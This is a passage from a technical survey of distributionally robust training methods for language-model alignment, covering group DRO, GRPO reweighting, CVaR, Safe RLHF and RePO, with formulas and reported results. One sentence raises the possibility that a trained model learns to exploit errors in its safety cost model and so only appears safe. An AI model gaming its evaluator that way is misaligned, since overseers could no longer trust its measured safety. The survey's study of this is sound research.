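STaR-DRO uses a running average of each group's loss and an update rule that can set a weight to exactly zero. It then converts the weights into multipliers between 1 and a ceiling. Only groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1. With nine groups, a ceiling of 10 and the paper's settings, a group with a third of the weight gets a multiplier of about 4.2. The easier groups still lose some relative influence, because the training loss is divided by the total of the multipliers, but the ceiling limits how much.

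Across the Llama models, STaR-DRO raised average F1 by 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.2 over standard group DRO. Validation loss, averaged over the groups, fell by 21.3% and 14.8% respectively. When models from two other families were included, group loss fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group. In one comparison, stronger regularization lowered the highest group loss from about 0.34 to 0.29 and the lowest from about 0.22 to 0.21. The task was to label medical messages, and the training used correct answers rather than preference pairs. The parts useful for preference training are the ideas of smoothing the losses and limiting how far the group weights can go.

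### When every sampled response fails

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that no weight can fix. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and computes its advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for response $j$, the mean and standard deviation are computed over all the responses to that prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

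Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If one of four responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong response gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The prompt then has no influence on the update, apart from the small penalty for drifting from the reference model. Multiplying the advantages by 15 still gives zero. The same happens when all four are correct, but then the model has less to learn.

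How often a prompt provides a signal depends on the chance that a single response succeeds:

| Chance that one response succeeds | Mixed results among 4 responses | Mixed results among 12 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 71.8% |
| 25% | 68.0% | 96.8% |

A prompt on which the model fails 99% of the time therefore provides no training signal in 96% of its appearances. Sampling more responses to such a prompt helps more than raising its weight. If the model never succeeds, it needs a good answer from another source, such as a person or a stronger model. DPO can use that answer directly as the chosen response.

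Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, but near-ties are also a problem. Four equally bad responses might score −2.00, −2.01, −2.02 and −2.03. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so training strongly updates the model on differences that may be noise.

### Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combined GRPO with group DRO for mathematics problems. They group prompts by difficulty, which the system works out during training. It records each prompt's pass@8 (how often at least one of eight responses was correct) over recent checks and sorts the prompts into ten bins by this rate. Prompts change bins as the model improves.

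Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages in each bin by a weight that grows with the bin's average loss, up to a cap of 15. Rollout-GDRO doesn't change the advantages. It changes how many responses the model samples per prompt, keeping the average at four. According to the theory behind it, this number should grow with the square root of the variance in a bin's training signal. If two bins are equally common and one has four times the variance of the other, the noisier bin would get about 5.3 responses per prompt and the other about 2.7.

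The paper is inconsistent about which bins are hard. Its definition puts prompts with a pass@8 below 10% in bin 0, which makes bin 0 the hardest. Yet one caption describes bin 0 as "solved tasks," and another describes the highest bins as the hardest. The definition fits the results better, because the largest model's prompts moved from bin 0 to bins 8 and 9 during training, as they should if bin 0 is the hardest and the model is improving.

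Later in training, most of the extra weight went to prompts in bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 60% and 90%, rather than to the hardest prompts. If attempts are independent, the model solves the prompts in bins 6 to 8 on about 11% to 25% of single attempts, so they are still difficult, but in bin 0 it succeeds on less than 1.3%. Early in training, the weights leaned toward bins easier than the typical prompt's, and only the largest model's weights eventually leaned slightly toward harder ones. For the smallest model, about 45% of the training prompts were still in bin 0 at the end.

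Prompts in bin 0 rarely produce a training signal, so neglecting them may be efficient. The neglect may also be a side effect of how the method defines loss. The loss that sets the weights is the negative of GRPO's training objective, plus a small penalty for drifting from the reference model. Each prompt's advantages add up to zero, so right after sampling, that objective averages zero for both easy and hard prompts. By these formulas, a high loss isn't a reliable sign that the model is failing on a bin.

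Both methods raised average pass@8 across a set of mathematics and science tests:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Panaganti and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 13% over GRPO, or 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, which tends to inflate the scores of all the methods.

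A small study on the MATH benchmark did measure the worst group. That group's success rate on a single attempt was 33.92% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more basic form of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The basic form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24, probably because it smooths the losses over time. With more than ten groups, these can't have been the ten difficulty bins, so the study provides little evidence about the prompts in bin 0.

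All of this concerns problems whose answers a program can check. A developer could build similar bins for safety prompts, using a grader to decide whether each response is acceptable. Those prompts should be sorted by how often a single attempt fails rather than by pass@8, which would count a prompt as passed even if seven of the model's eight responses were dangerous.

### Choosing the groups

Group DRO protects only the groups that someone defines, and a badly drawn group can take weight away from the prompts that do worst. Suppose overdose prompts make up 5% of a "medical" group and have a loss of 2.0, while the other medical prompts have a loss of 0.1. The medical group's average loss is then 0.195. If a coding group has a loss of 0.3, the algorithm moves weight away from medical prompts, including the overdose ones. If the overdose prompts had their own group, it would move weight toward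 them.

Dividing the data very finely also causes problems. The loss on a group of 20 pairs is noisy, and the model can memorize the pairs. The bound that Sagawa and colleagues proved also gets weaker as the number of groups increases. In a sensible group, the model's failures are likely to share a cause, they do a similar amount of harm, and there are enough examples for both training and a separate test. A developer might start with "overdose," "suicidal thoughts" and "everything else," and split a group further only when tests show that the model has a distinct weakness within it.

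Group DRO can still help when the group labels are imprecise. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues grouped the photographs by whether the person wore lipstick instead of by gender, and added four irrelevant features, such as eyeglasses, to make 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the right groups and 37.8% for training on the average loss. The substitute worked because lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, and a label unrelated to the cause of the failures would not have worked as well.

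Wrong preference labels are a bigger threat. If 20% of a group's labels are reversed at random, even the best possible model has an average loss of about 0.50 on that group, while a group with clean labels might reach 0.10. With a step size of 0.1, that gap of 0.4 raises the noisy group's relative weight by a factor of 55 over 100 steps, and its share from 50% to 98%. Almost all of the training then goes to a group on which the model cannot improve. A group of questions about taste, where people disagree, would have the same effect.

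Experts can check a sample of the pairs in any group whose weight keeps rising while its validation loss stays flat. If the labels are wrong, the developer should fix or remove them. If people disagree about the labels, the developer can estimate the lowest loss that any model could reach and subtract it from the group's loss, so that the weights depend only on errors the model could correct.

Unsolvable prompts cause different problems in GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, giving a prompt a large weight has no effect on the update when all its responses fail, but sampling extra responses for it uses computation that other prompts could have used. In DPO, an unsolvable group produces large gradients and can pull the model away from good answers to other prompts.

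If the data has no examples of a kind of prompt, group DRO can't account for the loss on it. Methods that don't need group labels can find failures that cut across the groups, but they also need examples.

### The cost of focusing on the worst group

A common objection is that group DRO is too conservative, because it accepts any loss in performance on other groups to improve the worst one. In the comparison with equal sampling, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0% when training on average loss and 93.5% with group DRO, so the average error more than doubled. Average accuracy fell less on the other two tasks, by 2.0 points on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

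Ramesh and colleagues accept the objection and suggest mixing the two objectives:

$$L = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g \;+\; \chi \max_g L_g$$

The weights $\mu_g$ can be the groups' natural shares or any other fixed weights, and $\chi$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the importance of the worst group. The paper leaves open how to choose $\chi$.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$. A common group with 99% of the data has a loss of $\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and a rare group has a loss of $(1-\theta)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$.

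| Objective | Best $\theta$ | Common group's loss | Rare group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only ($\chi = 0$) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Mixed ($\chi = 0.2$) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Worst group only ($\chi = 1$) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mixed objective cuts the rare group's loss by about a third while keeping the average loss far below that of pure group DRO. Raising $\chi$ above about 0.495 has no further effect, because the groups' losses are already equal at that point. A developer should try several small values of $\chi$ and compare both worst-group and average results on validation data.

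Limiting the weights is another way to limit the downside. In Jian and Yang's method, the developer sets how far the mix of groups can move from the training mix. If at most 10 percentage points of weight can move, a group with a 1% share cannot exceed 11% of the weight. Fodeh and colleagues cap the multiplier, which has a similar effect.

For safety, it also makes sense to limit which groups can count as the worst, so that a high loss on birthday messages does not take weight from overdose prompts. The developer can take the maximum only over groups where a failure could do serious harm and leave everything else in the average. Training then sacrifices some average performance only for prompts where the developer has decided that the tradeoff is worthwhile.

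## Robust training without group labels

Group DRO would require a list of every kind of prompt on which a model might fail, which nobody can write. Another form of DRO needs only the training data. It minimizes the worst-case loss over all distributions within a set distance of that data, so neglected groups don't need labels. In practice, this usually means giving more weight to the individual examples with the highest loss.

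### From a distance to a set of weights

Take a batch of $n$ preference pairs with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$. Ordinary training gives each pair a weight of $1/n$. The robust version lets an imaginary adversary choose the weights $q_i$, within limits, and trains the model on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q:\, D(q) \le \rho} \; \sum_i q_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

$D(q)$ measures how far the weights are from equal, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed.

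If $D$ is the KL divergence, then $D(q) = \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i)$. Replacing the limit with a price $\tau$ per unit of divergence, the adversary maximizes $\sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i)$ with weights that add up to 1. At the best choice, shifting a little weight from one pair to another gains nothing, so $\ell_i - \tau \log(n q_i)$ is the same for every pair. Solving for the weights gives

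$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

The parameter $\tau$ acts as a temperature. A larger radius corresponds to a lower temperature, which puts more weight on the highest losses.

A developer could instead cap each weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the highest-loss pairs, in order, until the weights sum to 1. The weighted loss becomes the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the pairs, which is CVaR. Training on CVaR is a form of DRO in which no pair can count more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight.

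Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, works differently again. The adversary takes a share $\rho$ of the weight from the lowest-loss pairs and gives all of it to the single worst pair. The table applies all three rules to a batch of five:

| Loss | Equal weights | KL, $\tau = 1$ | CVaR, worst 40% | Total variation, $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
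| 0.2 | 20% | 9% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 14% | 50% | 20% |
| 2.1 | 20% | 58% | 50% | 40% |
| Weighted loss | 0.70 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

KL and CVaR produce almost the same weighted loss here, but CVaR gives no weight to three of the five pairs, while KL gives some weight to all five and more weight to the worst one than CVaR does.

No group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data can have an average loss above the CVaR. If training brings the CVaR of the worst 1% down to 0.5, every group with a share of 1% or more has an average training loss of at most 0.5, even if no one has identified that group. The bound does not cover a group with a share of 0.05%. Batches also have to be large, because 1% of a batch of 64 is less than one pair.

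The effect of a given radius depends heavily on the distance measure. A total variation radius of 0.2 can raise a group's share from 1% to 21%. A KL radius of 0.01 can raise it from 1% to only about 2.7%, and putting all the weight on that group would take a KL radius of 4.6.

### Prompts, responses and preferences

A preference pair comes from three steps, and the distribution of the training data is a product of three parts:

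$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \text{label}) = \mu(x)\; \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\; P(\text{label} \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

After training, users may send different prompts, which changes $\mu$; the model may write different responses, which changes $\pi$; or the people who judge the responses may want different things. Neglect of rare prompts mostly concerns $\mu$, the distribution of prompts.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses changes in the prompts. It uses total variation weights in reward model training, the reinforcement learning step, and DPO.

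*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in preferences with two methods. KLDPO uses the exponential weights above. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one dataset into another. It approximates the worst case without reweighting, by adding a penalty to the DPO loss that grows with how sharply the loss changes when an example changes slightly. Formally, both methods allow all three parts of the distribution to shift at once. But KL weights can only change how much existing pairs count, so KLDPO can't prepare a model for a prompt or preference that never appears in the data.

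*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) also addresses preference learning, but with a different loss. The model generates two responses to a prompt, and a reward function scores them. The loss is the squared difference between the change in the responses' relative log-probability and the gap between their scores. The robust versions minimize this loss under the worst nearby distribution of prompts, responses and score gaps.

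In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) divide each response into at most eight spans and give more weight to the spans with the highest loss. They split the response at points where the model gave the next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability below 5%. This helps training focus on the step where a solution went wrong, but they did not design the method to find neglected kinds of prompts.

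Only some of the tests touch on safety:

| Method | Main target | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Prompts | Preference accuracy, with a separate safety category |
| Xu and colleagues | Preferences | Emotional tone, reward scores, reasoning and general ability |
| Sahu and Wells | Preferences | Emotional tone, reward scores, and preference accuracy on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness |
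| Jin and colleagues | Spans within a response | Mathematics, science questions and coding |

### Results on safety, difficult chat and mathematics

The test closest to the problem of rare or hard prompts is Mandal and colleagues' evaluation of reward models. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 400,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Its "Chat-Hard" category contains pairs that are difficult to tell apart. The scores are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs:

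| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.1$ | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.2$ | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.4$ | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| Robust, $\rho = 1.0$ | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At the best radius, safety didn't change and the hard chat category got worse. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but the standard errors of the two scores were 1.8 and 1.6, so some of the gain could be luck. In the one run with a detailed breakdown, most of the improvement came from one reasoning subset, which rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. None of the other six moved by more than five points.

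The collapse at larger radii follows from how total variation works. With $\rho = 0.4$, one pair gets more than 40% of the weight in every batch, whatever its size, and the easiest 40% of pairs get none. With $\rho = 1$, the model learns from only one pair per batch.

DPO reacted differently, with its accuracy on new pairs from the training distribution rising from 60.9% to 64.5% as the radius increased from 0 to 1. Protection against shifted prompts can't explain an improvement on unshifted ones, so the weights probably helped in another way. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, standard DPO scored 69.2%, and the robust versions ranged from 64.5% to 70.6% with no steady trend.

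Xu and colleagues first tested preference shift. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, then gradually changed the scoring to reward anger. The reward fell steadily for the model trained with ordinary DPO but stayed roughly level for those trained with KLDPO and WDPO. This is good evidence that KLDPO and WDPO can hedge between two known preferences, but it has little to do with rare prompts.

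The larger experiment used prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and scored the models on tests of general ability. For Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ scored 75% on following instructions, compared with 62% for DPO, and 22% on competition mathematics, compared with 3%. It did worse than DPO on multistep reasoning about stories, scoring 36% to DPO's 44%. DPO's mathematics score is suspicious, because a Llama model with an eighth of the parameters scored 8% after DPO. The DPO run may have damaged the larger model, and KLDPO may have scored higher mainly because it did less damage. At a temperature of 0.01, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times its weight. The model would then learn from very few pairs, which could by itself keep it closer to the original model.

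Jin and colleagues come closest to testing hard prompts, though only in mathematics and code. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and used reinforced token optimization, which rewards each token of a response using a DPO-trained model, as the baseline. On 500 competition problems, the baseline solved 18.0%. Adding KL weights raised this to 18.8%, and a version based on the chi-squared distance, which penalizes variation between the losses of different spans, raised it to 22.4%. When the researchers treated each response as one span, both versions solved 18.6%. On grade-school problems, the baseline solved 73.2% and the two robust versions solved 77.3% and 78.7%. Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers say their method offers no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

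The theory suggests robustness may also take more data. For a simplified model, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in WDPO's and KLDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and KLDPO, but only four times as much for DPO. Sahu and Wells point out a missing step in that proof and show that their own KL and Wasserstein methods reach the faster rate, so the slower rate may come from the proof technique rather than from robustness itself.

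### Wrong labels look like hard examples

Wrong labels raise the loss, so methods that upweight high-loss examples give mislabeled ones more weight. Group DRO has this problem too, but it averages the loss over each group, which dilutes the effect of a few bad labels. A method that weights pairs individually can give the mislabeled pairs themselves large weights.

This effect can be strong in DPO. In ordinary DPO, the influence of a pair with margin $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which never exceeds 1. KL weights with a temperature of 1 multiply this by $e^{\ell} = 1/\sigma(m)$, which gives $e^{-m}$ and has no upper limit. A pair's influence therefore keeps growing as the model more strongly favors the response labeled as worse.

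A method from 2024 does the reverse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, call it Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO." Its loss is

$$L = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]$$

which gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. Wu and colleagues describe this as guarding against a worst case, but the formula selects the nearby distribution on which the model does best. They give an example with one correctly labeled pair with a loss of 0.1 and one flipped pair with a loss of 1.0. At $\beta' = 0.1$, Dr. DPO gives the correct pair nearly all of the weight. KL-based DRO at the same temperature would give it to the flipped one.

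Consider a batch of 100 pairs. The model ranks 90 correctly with a margin of 4. Five are real failures with a margin of −1, and five have wrong labels that the model confidently contradicts, with a margin of −4. The table shows each kind's share of the total influence on the update, ignoring the direction of each pair's push:

| Method | 90 easy pairs | 5 real failures | 5 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
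| Ordinary DPO | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| KL weights, $\tau = 1$ | 1% | 5% | 95% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 60% | 37% | 3% |

KL weights, meant to rescue the real failures, leave them with less influence than they had in ordinary DPO. The cap in CVaR limits the damage. Dr. DPO looks best, but only because the example says which labels are wrong. If the five pairs with a margin of −4 were dangerous answers that the model confidently preferred, Dr. DPO would almost ignore the worst failures in the batch. (Dropping hard pairs altogether is a cruder version of the same bet.)

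Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by randomly flipping labels in about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic and training Pythia-2.8B on them:

| | DPO, no flips | Dr. DPO, no flips | DPO, 40% flipped | Dr. DPO, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 63.6% | 66.2% | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Win rate against the dataset's chosen response | 54.4% | 56.7% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO's accuracy gains held at every level of label flipping. The researchers suggest that it helped even without added flips because the original data already contained errors. GPT-4's win-rate judgments are harder to trust because Dr. DPO did better with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. Both measures are averages over ordinary dialogues, so they can't show whether the method worsened performance on rare prompts.

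A developer who wants to protect rare prompts can first have experts check the few hundred pairs with the highest weights, as they would check a suspect group in group DRO. Training with a cap or a high temperature is then less risky, because most of the remaining high-loss pairs are real failures.

### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Even with correct labels, guarding against the worst case can make a model too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this happens because standard DRO evaluates a model by its worst possible reward. They propose using its worst possible regret instead, where regret is the gap between its reward and that of the best model for the same situation. Their method addresses errors in the reward model rather than a shift in prompts.

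Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, and these scores could be wrong by a total of 3. The table compares three ways of choosing between them:

| Probability of A | Expected score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 67% | 1.67 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

Standard DRO splits the probability evenly, which discards the information that A is probably better. The regret version gives A two-thirds of the probability, which hedges against error but still uses the ranking.

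Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a small bonus added to the rewards in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with one reward model and evaluated it with another, averaging over five runs. The best improvement in the second reward model's score was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for standard DRO. A simpler regret method, which gave the whole bonus to one response, reached only 1.17, so the result depends on how the bonus is distributed. They measured average reward on general chat prompts and did not separately test safety or performance on the worst prompts.

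Using regret could also help when the uncertainty concerns prompts. Regret subtracts the lowest loss that any model could reach, the same correction that helps group DRO when people disagree about labels, so training would not put extra weight on prompts where the disagreement is a matter of taste. Regret would not solve the problem of wrong labels, because a large model can usually memorize a wrong label, and the regret on that pair stays high until it does.

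## Setting safety limits for each prompt and for the worst outcomes

The methods so far change how much each example counts toward a single loss. Another approach scores harm separately from helpfulness and limits the harm. In principle this suits rare, dangerous prompts, because a limit can apply to an outcome no matter how rarely it happens. But the best-known version limits only the average harm, so it can miss the same failures as training that minimizes the average loss.

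### An average limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced the standard method. Labelers compare the same two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they prefer a detailed answer for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness. The helpfulness labels are used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness labels to train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

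Comparisons show only which response is more harmful, not where harm begins. Labelers therefore also mark each response as safe or harmful, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response and $y_2$ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

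where $s$ is 1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term ranks the two responses. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so that a cost of zero marks the boundary.

Dai and colleagues began with a strict goal, which was to maximize the average reward while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

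$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le -d$$

The developer can use $d$ to set a safety margin. During training, the model maximizes the average of $r - \lambda C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the example by Peng and colleagues, the two costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which is below the limit of zero. The multiplier therefore falls toward zero, and training stops penalizing the unsafe response. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation." It can also make a model needlessly cautious, because lowering the first cost from −10 to −20 reduces the average as much as lowering the second from 5 to −5.

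### Penalizing only the positive part

Peng and colleagues proposed rectified policy optimization (RePO) in October 2024 and revised the work in 2025. RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, $C^+ = \max(C, 0)$. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Since $C^+ $ is never negative, its average is zero only if every response is safe, so requiring an average of zero restores the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed.

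In each training step, RePO uses responses with a cost of zero or less only to improve helpfulness. For responses with a cost above zero, it weights helpfulness by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harm reduction by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. It then increases $\lambda$ by a learning rate times the batch's average positive cost, up to a cap, and never lowers it.

One experiment reproduced the flaw by using prompts on which Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, already had an average cost below zero even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. By the end of training, the model trained with Safe RLHF still gave unsafe responses to about a third of the prompts in each batch, while the one trained with RePO gave only a few.

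The main comparison used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta. It included SACPO, a method related to DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
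| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's.

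The cost model that produced these scores also guided RePO's training, so a language model that had learned to exploit its errors would look safe. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, and it found far more unsafe responses. The two safety columns are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 mostly judged a different set of prompts. Still, GPT-4 reversed the cost model's ranking of Safe RLHF above SACPO on Alpaca-7B. RePO came first on both models under both judges, which is better evidence than either percentage. But GPT-4 rated 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses unsafe, so the strict goal was still far from met.

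The RePO and Safe RLHF models differed in more than the positive part, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that part alone. For Alpaca-7B, they used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had published. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained Safe RLHF themselves, with a learning rate 2.5 times lower than RePO's.

RePO stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but its penalty is still an average over prompts. Suppose overdose prompts make up 0.05% of training prompts, their average positive cost is 5, and every other response is safe. The batch average is then 0.0025. With the learning rate used for Alpaca-7B, $\lambda$ would need 56,000 updates to rise from its starting value of 1 to its cap of 15.

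### The worst responses and the worst prompts

CVaR, the average over the worst share of cases, seems a natural thing to limit instead, but a developer first has to decide whether the cases are responses or prompts. Suppose harmful responses have a harm score of 5 and all others have a score of −5. One model always responds harmfully to one prompt in ten, while another responds harmfully to every prompt 10% of the time.

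| Measure | Always harmful on one prompt in ten | Harmful 10% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −4 | −4 |
| Worst tenth of all responses | 5 | 5 |
| Worst tenth of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | −4 | 5 |
| Worst tenth of prompts, by average cost | 5 | −4 |

A model that neglects a rare, hard kind of prompt resembles the first model. Looking at the worst responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts would not reveal the neglect.

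*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) presents risk-averse RLHF, which generates a response to each prompt in a batch and updates the model only on the lowest-scoring responses in that batch. Doing this from the beginning would leave the model few successful responses to learn from. Training therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on good text, uses every response in the batch at first, and then reduces that share at a constant rate.

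They tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models. One task was to continue a movie review in a positive tone, and two others were to continue toxic text without toxicity. The scores below are for GPT-2 on the most negative or toxic prompts, averaged over three runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
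| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the toxicity tasks were large compared with the variation between runs. The result on movie reviews is less certain because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. Fluency fell slightly. On the review task, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4, where a higher value means the model predicts a fixed sample of good text less well.

A response can improve the tail score without being better. One prompt was a review that called a movie awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting." The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved." This contradicts the rest of the review, but it scored 0.69, while ordinary RLHF's continuation scored −1.50.

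A risk-averse model has a fixed level of caution. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues made the level adjustable by giving the model the share $\alpha$ as an extra input. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big]$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, and $Y$ is a random response to prompt $x$. A small $\alpha$ makes the model focus on its very worst responses. A second network predicts the score that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest for each prompt, and responses below that threshold receive a penalty.

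They trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at five levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at four levels in between. One task was to reduce harm in responses to prompts from the Safe RLHF data. For the worst 20% of responses, the adjustable model's average safety score was 8.54, nearly matching the 8.58 of a model trained only for the 20% level. A model trained for the 90% level scored 5.57.

It is less clear that anyone should turn the caution down. The model trained for the worst 10% scored 9.14 on the worst 80% of responses, almost as high as the adjustable model's 9.19. A less cautious setting would have to make answers more helpful to be worth using, and the safety score does not measure helpfulness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose $\alpha$. They warn that people could misuse the setting to make a model less careful, and recommend restricting it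 to a tested range.

Their objective takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, as in the third row of the table above. They describe the earlier risk-averse method the same way, although its algorithm selects the lowest scores from the whole batch. The difference matters for neglected groups because, if overdose prompts make up 0.05% of the data, they get only 0.05% of the weight in the risk-conditioned objective, however bad their worst responses are.

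### A limit with a confidence guarantee

Any limit on harm has to rely on an estimate from a finite sample, so a model can appear to meet it by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it adds a safety margin to the estimated average cost, and the margin grows with the spread of the costs. It then tests the finished model on $m$ prompts that it kept out of training, and accepts the model only if

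$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; \tau$$

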